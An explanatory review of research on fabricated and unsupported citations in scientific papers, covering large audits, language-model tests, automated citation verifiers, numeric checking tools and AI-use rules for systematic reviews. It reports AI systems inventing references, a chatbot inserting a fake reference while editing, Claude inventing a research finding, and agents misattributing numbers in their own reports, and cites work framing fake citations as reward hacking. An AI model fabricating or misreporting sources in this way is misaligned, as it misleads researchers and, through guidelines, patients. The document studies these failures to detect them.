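In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) describe checking 2.47 million papers added to PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, between January 2023 and February 2026. They examined the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number. Software looked up each number and compared the record with the reference. Where the two disagreed, a language model set aside harmless differences, such as the shortened title "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" for a real article about people with intellectual disabilities. The software then searched four databases for the remaining works. The researchers counted a work found under another number as a reference error and a work found nowhere as a fabrication.

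The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. Both of its headline figures rose between 2023 and early 2026. Fabricated references increased from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers, and the share of papers with at least one increased from one in 2,828 to one in 277, or 36 per 10,000. Reading 56.9 as the number of affected papers per 10,000 therefore overstates that number by more than half.

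The units are also muddled for review articles. CIDRAP gives rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers. The Chinese text of an interview with Topaz by 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, presents these as counts of fabricated references. However, the average for all papers was 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000, which would match those rates only if nearly every paper were a review. The rates make sense as counts of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which averaged 11.4 per 10,000. Reviews were therefore 57% more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference. But they also have longer reference lists, as Topaz points out, so the risk per reference may be no higher.

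Three people checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts and put its precision at 91%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, which Topaz and colleagues describe as agreement in about seven of every ten cases. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the raw agreement must have been higher. At 91% precision, about 360 of the 4,046 references were false alarms. Spread evenly, that would be 1.5 per 10,000 papers, far too few to explain a rise from 4 to 57.

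The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. They also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. Most of these were websites, books and reports, but an invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so some of the excluded references were probably fabricated.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. They searched scholarly databases for each title, allowing small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1% on the first pass. After they removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they found some of those on Google Scholar.

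Zhao and colleagues did not assume that the rest were inventions. Some titles had always been impossible to match because of garbled text or obscure journals, and the share was fairly stable until late 2022. In essence, they subtracted that earlier share:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

Ordinary typing errors cancel out if they are about as common as before. The method can't show which references are fake, and any other change that made titles harder to match would inflate the result. The method could also miss fakes that authors had copied from each other, because the researchers accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

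By August 2025 the estimated share of hallucinated references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The widely quoted total of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data stop in August. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers had examined one paper in ten. "Roughly 150,000" would better convey the precision of the estimate.

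### Why the audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years.

For the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks to publishers. Its software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. The flagged references in another 22 were real, and 13 cases remained unclear.

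| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers with a fabricated reference, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications in all fields with an invalid reference, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Fabricated share of checked references, late 2025 | About 0.013% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hallucinated share of references in PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% |

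(The 0.013% comes from dividing 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the audit's average of 39 checked references per paper.)

The hand count suggests that the *Lancet* figures are a minimum. Its rate of affected papers is about seven times as high, even though the journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious publications and not the few hundred others that the software had flagged. Differences between fields could explain part of the gap. Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 are affected, assuming that the rate is the same for smaller publishers and other fields.

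### Did language models cause the rise?

Both audits found that the steepest increase began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues consider this consistent with the spread of language models in late 2022 and 2023, followed by 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. The dates match only loosely, since 200 days after ChatGPT's release was June 2023, about a year before the steepest increase. Preprints don't have to wait for peer review, yet they also became much worse only from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the increase steepened when AI tools began to search for and assemble citations automatically, but they did not test this.

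Other changes in the same years may have contributed. Practical Neurology lists paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and deliberate misconduct among the causes that the *Lancet* audit could not rule out. Topaz and colleagues found the same two core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on unrelated topics such as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills may also use language models, so the explanations overlap.

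Comparisons between papers are better evidence than timing. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the wording of abstracts how heavily each arXiv subfield used language models. Subfields with heavier use had more hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with heavier use. Inexperience could contribute to both the heavier use and the hallucinated citations, because newer researchers may rely more on these tools and are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. Last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated citations had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%.

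Some authors have admitted how fabricated references got into their papers. *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news report by 李 and 梅 (2026), describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors apparently started with identifiers for real papers and ended up with false references after what looked like a clerical task.

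Topaz had a similar experience. Topaz polished a commentary with a chatbot and checked all the references, but the chatbot had added a fake one that only the journal's editor noticed. These cases show that some fabricated references in papers come from language models. Together with the correlations, they make it very likely that the models explain much of the increase, though nobody yet knows how much.

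### Will newer models end the problem?

The audited papers came out by February 2026, so their authors mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews and 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other recent models still did.

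*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Without web search, the models fabricated between 10.2% and 98.4% of the biomedical references they were asked for. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it answered only about half the time. The two tests used different tasks and models, so both results can be right. Researchers should get fewer fabricated references if they use a recent model with a search tool, but they still run a serious risk of getting them if they ask a model to recall references.

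Zhao and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, in which models learn the fake references now in the literature and repeat them. The test of 26 models gives some reassurance, because the models generally fabricated new references instead of repeating known fakes.

### How much do journals stop?

Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The sample includes only manuscripts that a journal accepted, so it omits any paper that an editor rejected because of its fake references. Journals may therefore catch more than 15% of hallucinated references.

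Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The head of Grounded AI said that its tool flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published papers. The company has a commercial interest in screening, but if that ratio is roughly right, journals stop far more than 15%. Preprint servers have less opportunity to do so, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass arXiv's moderation.

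Correction is slow once a paper is published. Topaz said in the interview that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when the team checked, which leaves about 45 that had been. Many of the papers were only months old, and *PNAS* took nine months to retract the brain commentary, so the uncorrected share should fall somewhat.

How much a fake reference damages a paper depends on how the paper uses it. ChatGPT had suggested references for a dental paper that was later corrected because one citation was corrupted, and a co-author said the error did not affect the conclusions. In a systematic review, however, the cited studies are the data. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes treating an invented citation as possible misconduct when it serves as data.

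Language models may also affect which scientists get credit. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in hallucinated references in arXiv papers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. If models suggested those references, a review could have no errors in its reference list and still overlook good work by less famous researchers.

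### A real reference with a wrong number

Neither audit checked whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it. Both would pass a paper that wrongly cited the Swedish mammography trial as showing a significant fall in interval cancers, because the trial's title and PubMed number are genuine. They would also pass a paper that gave a correct figure without its confidence interval.

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Claude summarized a 2018 study of poetry workshops, which Sam Illingworth had co-written, as proof that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and contained no such figure. If another researcher had copied the claim with a correct reference to the study, a reference checker would not have caught the error.

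Zhao and colleagues believe that this kind of error is more common than invented titles. Tests of the tools' own output support this, since unsupported citations usually far outnumber nonexistent ones. But authors may remove more of one kind than the other, so we can't infer the rate in published papers from those tests. Human authors also make such errors, so any count would need a baseline from before 2023, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for titles.

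### Do readers notice?

Researchers who use these tools often distrust them. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight academics who used generative AI for research writing, four in computer science and the others in biology, English and political science. One said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." The interviewees did not let the models write literature reviews on their own, and described checking papers against the original PDFs or searching for each title.

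Several participants said that when a model rewrote a paragraph, it sometimes moved a citation from one claim to another. A request to improve the grammar could therefore turn a correct citation into a misattribution after the author had already checked it, and a title search would miss the error. The participant who could not trust the models also wanted them to reduce a paper to two or three sentences with its main results and implications. That would save time, but a summary that short leaves little room for doses, comparison groups and confidence intervals.

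Eight interviews can show how people work, but not how common their habits are or how many errors they catch. Caution doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors, as Topaz found. Illingworth recognized the invented 27% only as an author of the study. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. That experiment studied deception, which differs from the case of a doctor reading a summary that has one wrong figure but wasn't meant to deceive. A closer test would plant errors in cited medical summaries, give clinicians a realistic amount of time, and count how many they found with and without access to the sources.

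### From a study to a patient

In the interview, Topaz says that systematic reviews build on earlier reviews, guidelines build on systematic reviews, and doctors follow the guidelines. Systematic reviews depend less on earlier reviews than this suggests, because they are supposed to draw on the original studies, and their authors may use earlier reviews mainly to find those studies.

Systematic reviews are therefore the best place to catch a bad number. If a narrative review claims that AI support "cuts interval cancers by 12%", systematic reviewers who return to the trial report will find the context that the claim left out. They will also discover if a cited study was invented, because they won't be able to obtain the paper to extract its data. This doesn't work if they copy the figure from the narrative review or accept a model's extraction without checking it.

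Errors are harder to catch after a review is published. A guideline panel often works from summary tables. If a table has columns for the absolute effect and the certainty of the evidence, the panel can see when that context is missing, but it is unlikely to notice a wrong figure in a complete row unless a member knows the trial. A doctor who reads the final recommendation may never see the figure, and a patient has even less chance of questioning it.

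Fake citations have reached at least one prominent policy document, a report on children's health that the US government's Make America Healthy Again commission published in May 2025. Zhao and colleagues give government reports as an example of where hallucinated content has appeared, and cite a *Science* article headlined "Trump officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children's health". The report was not a clinical guideline, and fake citations alone do not show that its claims were false or that anyone received different treatment because of them.

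None of these studies shows harm to a patient. In a university press release quoted by CIDRAP, Topaz said the discovery "directly impacts patients" because doctors rely on guidelines. The risk is plausible, but the *Lancet* audit counted references in papers and did not trace any of them into a guideline or a treatment decision. To demonstrate harm, researchers would have to find a guideline whose advice depended on the faulty evidence and show that patients fared worse because their doctors followed it. They could start by running the same reference checks on guidelines, then comparing the numbers behind each recommendation with the original studies.

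## Can software check whether a source supports a claim?

To detect that a review cites a real paper for a wrong number, software has to compare the claim with the paper's text. Developers build programs that do this, called verifiers, into research tools, and researchers use them to measure most of the published rates of citation support. A faulty verifier can therefore make a review worse and also distort estimates of how good reviews are.

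### How an automated check works

*Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes reports with text and images, follows the usual procedure. It splits each paragraph into claims that contain one fact each. For example, "AI support cut interval cancers by 12% and reading workload by 44%" would become two claims. A model compares each claim with the references cited in that paragraph. If a claim seems unsupported, the model checks it again using the full text of the references, and revises or removes it if it fails again. The model doesn't recheck claims that pass the first time, so this design corrects false alarms better than missed errors.

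Some verifiers output yes or no. Others output a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags every citation that scores below a chosen threshold. The verifier may be a large language model or a much smaller model trained to detect whether one text implies another.

Software can fail before it compares a claim with its source, because it may not be able to fetch the source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish works that do not exist from works it could not reach. The researchers used a language model with web search to recheck the 31,980 citations that the first check had labeled fabricated or unverifiable. They accepted the citations that the first check had labeled real without rechecking them, a rule that had worked on earlier data but failed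 on this set.

Even with the source, a verifier can accept a citation just because the source and the claim share a topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real legal citations by replacing either the whole case or only the page number. When models missed a wrong page number, it was because the page was on the right topic. When told to check the cited page, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations.

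### The same citations, scored by five verifiers

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five verifiers on the same answers to scientific questions. Four open-weight models wrote the answers using the published prompts of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also without either system. The most lenient verifier rated about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest about 18%.

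They also tested the verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact. *Recall* is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The last column gives the share of citations flagged in a sample of 300 from the AI-written answers. Goo and colleagues report this share for three of the verifiers.

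| Verifier | Recall on SciFact | Specificity on SciFact | Flagged in AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained for this task | 0.90 | 0.54 | 4.3% |
| OpenScholar's own checking step | 0.50 | 0.92 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 6.7% |
| RAGAS, a widely used scoring tool | 0.30 | 0.96 | – |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 | 17.7% |

The verifiers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues measured this with an agreement score, calculated as twice the number of citations both verifiers flagged, divided by the two verifiers' total number of flags. Each pair scored between 0.27 and 0.30, although the same verifiers largely agreed on which citations were supported (0.90 to 0.96). The published percentages imply the counts below, and the last column shows the highest score two verifiers could reach with those numbers of flags.

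| Pair | Citations flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

AttrScore and DeBERTa disagree mainly because DeBERTa is stricter, since it also flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged. AttrScore and GPT-4o are about equally strict but flagged only five of the same citations, so they must be using different criteria for support. An editor who used AttrScore to choose which citations to check would mostly check different ones from an editor who used GPT-4o.

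### Why the measured rate differs from the true one

Let p be the true share of unsupported citations, r the verifier's recall and s its specificity. The verifier correctly flags a share s of the unsupported citations and wrongly flags a share 1 − r of the supported ones, so:

measured rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Suppose a review has 1,000 citations, of which 50 (5%) are unsupported. A verifier with AttrScore's error rates on SciFact would flag 27 of the 50 unsupported citations and 95 of the 950 supported ones, so the measured rate of unsupported citations would be 12%. A verifier with GPT-4o's error rates would flag 46 unsupported citations and 513 supported ones, for a measured rate of 56%. The stricter verifier catches more errors, but 92% of its flags are false alarms.

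These error rates come from one test set and clearly do not apply to the AI-written answers. With a recall of 0.46, GPT-4o would have flagged 54% of citations even if all were sound, but it flagged only 6.7%. DeBERTa should have flagged at least 75% but flagged 17.7%, so it must have accepted at least 82% of the supported citations in those answers, compared with 25% on SciFact. One likely reason is that a model given a passage to write from stays close to its wording, which makes support easier to recognize.

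This weakens part of Goo and colleagues' explanation for the wide range. They attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict verifiers rejecting good citations, and cite the recall of 0.25 as evidence. They are probably right that strict verifiers raise the rate. But nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so we don't know how many of DeBERTa's 53 flags were false alarms, or what the true rate was.

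If r and s are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − (1 − r)) / (r + s − 1)

For the 56% in the example, this gives (0.559 − 0.54) / 0.38, which is the correct 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It dates from 1978 and came from medical testing. They write it for the share of answers judged correct, but the algebra is the same. Applying GPT-4o's SciFact error rates to its 6.7% would give a true rate of about −125%. An impossible result like this suggests that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of text.

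Lee and colleagues therefore have people label a sample, estimate r and s from it, and report a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. In one of their examples, it took about 200 labelled cases to narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points, which is still too wide to distinguish a 3% rate from a 10% one. The correction also becomes unstable when r + s is close to 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With DeBERTa's SciFact figures, r + s − 1 is 0.22, so a one-point error in the measured rate would become a 4.5-point error in the corrected rate.

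### Are newer verifiers better?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the smaller models are older. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a report covering 25 subjects. The researchers had planted errors in about 60% of its claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and exaggerated numbers. The models caught about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all the negated claims.

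The verifiers were much worse at recognizing sound citations, rejecting 18% to 47% of those that the reference labels counted as supported, depending on the model. If they rejected sound citations at the same rate in ordinary reports, a report with perfect citations would score only 53% to 82%. An earlier study by the same group used this scoring procedure and gave closed models 39% to 77%, so false rejections may explain a good part of those apparently low scores. A more expensive verifier would not necessarily help, because price did not predict accuracy, even though prices differed by a factor of 49.

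The test used a single report with only about 115 supported citations. Six language models proposed the reference labels, and one person reviewed them. These labels may be too strict. About 40% of the claims had no planted error, but only 18% of all citations were labeled as supported, so more than half of the untouched claims must have failed too.

Verifiers do better when the text to check is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back each clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation, so the verifier didn't need to search a long paper. The verifier agreed with two human annotators (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.85), though on only 70 cases. The choice of verifier still mattered, since one alternative agreed with the first at only 0.65.

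*GANDR* (2026) reports similar success with legal claims. Its checker found 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80% of its flags were justified. Both figures cover only the 131 claims on which two annotators agreed, leaving out 17 on which they disagreed. The excluded claims were probably the hardest, so the checker may perform worse in practice.

A single verifier seems more reliable for comparing rates of unsupported claims than for measuring them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two verifiers to check 2,000 claims by Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% unsupported and the other 11.0%, but both gave finance the highest rate of any subject. However, a verifier could be unusually strict with one system's writing style, which would distort a ranking of systems.

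### A threshold with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues propose split conformal calibration as a way to use an imperfect verifier safely. A user decides what share of bad citations the check may miss, then sets the cutoff from labelled examples instead of accepting the verifier's own.

1. Collect n citations that people have found to be unsupported.
2. Have the verifier score each one for support, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
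3. Choose α, the acceptable chance of missing an unsupported citation.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
5. Flag every new citation whose score is at or below the k-th score on the list.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90, so the 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. To see why this works, imagine adding the score of a new unsupported citation to the 99 on the list. If the new citation is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is at or below the threshold, so the chance of catching it is 90%. (Tied scores can only raise this chance.)

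The 90% figure holds even if the verifier is inaccurate. A poor verifier gives many bad citations high scores, which raises the threshold and produces more false alarms.

Adding 1 to n matters when examples are scarce. With 25 examples, k is 24. In simulations of that case, the rule caught 92% of bad citations, while an ordinary 90th percentile caught 85%. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, and the only way to guarantee catching 90% of bad citations is to flag every citation.

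The guarantee covers the chance of catching an unsupported citation, averaged over the sets of examples a user might have collected, so the chance can be lower with a particular set. It does not limit how many sound citations the rule will flag or ensure that a supported claim is true. When Goo and colleagues compared AttrScore's verdicts with the correct yes-or-no conclusions of medical studies, agreement was close to zero (kappa 0.02). They had expected this, because AttrScore compares a claim with a passage and does not judge the research.

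#### When the new errors are harder

A threshold set to catch 90% of bad citations is reliable only if new bad citations resemble the examples used to set it. Goo and colleagues made their examples by pairing each claim with a different passage from the same paper. These mismatches are easy to spot, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. The threshold did catch 90% of further examples made the same way.

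They then applied the same threshold to 71 SciFact claims whose cited passages were on the right subject but contradicted them. The average score was 0.50, and the threshold caught only 37% of these claims. Citing the Swedish mammography trial for a "significant" fall in interval cancers is an error of this kind, which is the most important kind to catch in a review.

Setting a new threshold from the harder examples brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the rule would then have flagged about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers. The original threshold flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. In a review with 200 citations, a person would have to check 92 of them instead of 6 to 12. Real errors are probably a mix of easy and hard ones, so the actual number to check should fall between these figures.

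Goo and colleagues advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate the verifier's threshold. But the verifier only flags citations with low scores, so this sample leaves out the unsupported citations it missed, and the new threshold could never be higher than the old one. A random sample of all citations would be better, but it takes much more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them means labelling about 2,000.

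Before flagging a citation, the software looks for a better source among the other passages the system retrieved. In tests, a simple keyword search put the right passage first 69% of the time, and the verifier then checked the match. In the AI-written answers, however, most of the truly unsupported claims had no supporting passage to find.

Other researchers have used conformal calibration to delete doubtful claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict factuality targets often left an empty answer, which the usual measure counts as fully factual. The method's factuality guarantee also failed when the calibration data differed from the real questions, or when misleading claims were mixed in. For a scientific review, flagging doubtful claims is better than deleting them, because a deleted claim may have been correct and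 the reader wouldn't know it was missing.

### Checking numbers without a language model

Numbers look easier to check than prose because a program can compare them exactly, and programs did this long before language models wrote reviews. The tool statcheck recalculates p-values from the test results printed beside them in psychology papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of roughly 250,000 p-values that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. GRIM, a test from 2017, finds averages that are impossible for the reported sample size. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 can't be right.

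Both tools need only the paper itself. They detect numbers that contradict each other, so they can miss a real number copied from the wrong group if it is consistent with the numbers around it. Statcheck also needs the test results, which summaries often leave out.

#### Searching the sources for the number

In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to check numbers against sources. Nomad is an agent that explores a collection of documents and writes reports about what it finds. The checking program extracts every number from a sentence, table row or list item and converts it to a standard form, so that "$1.5M" becomes 1500000. It then searches for the number, starting with the nearest citation, and scores it according to where it appears.

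| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section or in the agent's working history | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence cites a different one | 0.4 |
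| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence cites a different one | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, because the cited pages could not be opened | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, or no citation exists | 0 |

A report's score is the average over all its numbers. The program usefully separates missing citations from wrong ones, and it rightly penalizes wrong ones more, because they send the reader to the wrong place. But the scoring is generous to numbers found in the agent's working history, since even a number the agent made up in its notes would get half credit.

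Nomad's reports received grounding scores of 60 to 68 out of 100. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 65 to 78 and did better than Nomad in three of four comparisons. But Jia and colleagues also give simple counts, in which 76–84% of Nomad's numbers were grounded and only 22–33% of OpenAI's. These counts reverse the ranking, so a grounding score means little unless readers know how it was calculated.

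A larger problem is that a matching number may describe something else. Jia and colleagues give the example of a report that cites a source for 15% revenue growth when the source gives 15% as the growth in users. The program would give that number the highest score. It can also reject a correct number that the writer calculated, such as a 12% reduction when the paper gives only the ratio of 0.88. Jia and colleagues therefore add a language model that judges whether the source supports the whole claim, but this model has the same problems as other verifiers.

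In *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026), reviewers examined 192 answers to financial questions and found 37 with citations that did not support them. In 27 of the 37, the numbers were right. A separate check of support caught all 27, but one scored 0.79, just below the 0.8 needed to pass.

#### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common this error is in papers where AI agents reported their own experiments. The sources were the agents' result files, not published literature. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by nine agents and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 were not in the files. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

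One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. In others, an agent reported the result of a single run as the average of three, or credited the proposed method with a score from the method it was meant to beat. One reported result, 1.57, matched only the logged time, in seconds, of a step. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

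Searching the files for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many values that almost any number turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the last digits of a reported number, the search still found the altered number 88% of the time.

Their own checker uses no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the files:

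score = shared words / √(all distinct words × words in the claim)

If a sentence has nine meaningful words, a file entry has four and they share three, they have ten distinct words between them. The score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or 0.32, which is above the required minimum of 0.12. The checker then repeats the calculation with each of ten slightly different numbers in place of the real one, and certifies the real number only if it scores higher than all ten.

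One agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Its files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result, and the human annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

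Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper. Of the 126 labelled numbers that it did not certify, 80 (63%) were also traceable, so treating an uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Because Claude accepted about twice as many numbers overall, the gap was smaller as a share of accepted numbers. About 11% of the numbers Claude accepted were unsupported, compared with 8% for the checker. The two methods worked best together. On the claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

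The researchers did the labelling themselves, and all the papers came from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences. The checker also relies on files in which every value has a label. When software checks a literature review, searching for the value alone should produce fewer accidental matches, because a published paper has far fewer numbers than an agent's files. But the paper's tables are often harder for a program to read.

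Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert numbers directly from their result files instead of retyping them. A review-writing system could similarly insert each number from a record like the one for the mammography trial. The checker could then compare labels, and a person would need to confirm each record only once, however many times the review used the number.

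## What do reporting rules and human checks add?

Verifiers miss some bad citations and reject some good ones, so a person still has to check at least part of an AI-written review. Four organizations that publish or support systematic reviews have agreed on rules for authors who use AI. They are Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The rules make authors responsible for what a model produces and require them to disclose its use. Nobody seems to have shown yet that reviews written under these rules contain fewer errors.

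### Accountability, disclosure and justification

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position. It applies to authors who publish with the four organizations, so it does not bind a doctor who asks a chatbot for a summary or a researcher who posts a preprint.

According to the statement, "an author is accountable for the content, methods, and findings of their evidence synthesis". Authors are also accountable for the decision to use AI, so they can't blame the developer if a model misreports a trial.

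Flemyng and colleagues expect authors to disclose any use of AI in which the tool reaches or proposes a judgment. Examples are choosing eligible studies, extracting data, rating bias or certainty, and drafting text about the overall strength of the evidence. Authors should give the tool's name, version, date of use and purpose, state their own interests in it, and describe the likely effect of its limitations and how they verified its output.

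Authors generally don't have to disclose AI use that only improved spelling, grammar or structure, but this kind of editing can also alter citations. While polishing Topaz's commentary, a chatbot added a fake reference. Academics also told Nogueira and colleagues that models sometimes move a citation when they rewrite a paragraph.

To justify using an AI tool, review authors have to show that its methods are sound and that using it does "not undermine the trustworthiness or reliability of the synthesis or its conclusions". They can cite published evaluations, preferably on similar topics, or pilot the tool in their own review. Flemyng and colleagues also want authors to consider who will use the review and how much error those readers could tolerate. In a rapid review, for example, one person often screens all the abstracts, so adding AI as a second screener could improve the review.

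The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations from more than 30 authors. Version 4 came out in early March 2026, according to Cochrane (2026). Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, list duties for four groups. Authors remain responsible for the review and should report their use of AI and obey the law. Methodologists should evaluate tools impartially. Organizations that produce reviews should write clear policies and monitor how their staff use AI. Developers should test their tools openly and disclose where they work badly.

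Cochrane has required a section on AI use in reviews of treatments and other interventions since 5 January 2026, and in all other types of review since 4 May, according to its *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026). Authors must also declare any financial or non-financial interest in the AI tools they used.

### What may a model do at each stage?

The third RAISE paper, which Cochrane recommends to authors as its March 2026 guidance, sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "not acceptable" to "acceptable for use". One category in between requires *verification*, meaning that a person reads the whole output and corrects it. Another requires *validation within the review*, meaning that the authors test the tool on their own material and rely on it only if it does well enough, for example as well as people do.

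The first two rows of this table come from an extract that Cochrane published when it announced the tools for its platform study. The other rows come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software and warns that the interpretation is its own.

| Task | Recommendation for language models |
|---|---|
| Drafting the question or protocol | A person must verify the output |
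| Getting a first sense of the literature | Acceptable, but not as the formal search |
| Screening studies | Validate within the review |
| Extracting data | Validate within the review |
| Judging the risk of bias | Use only alongside human judgment, and validate within the review |
| Combining numerical results across studies | Not acceptable |
| Interpreting results or summarizing several studies | Not recommended |

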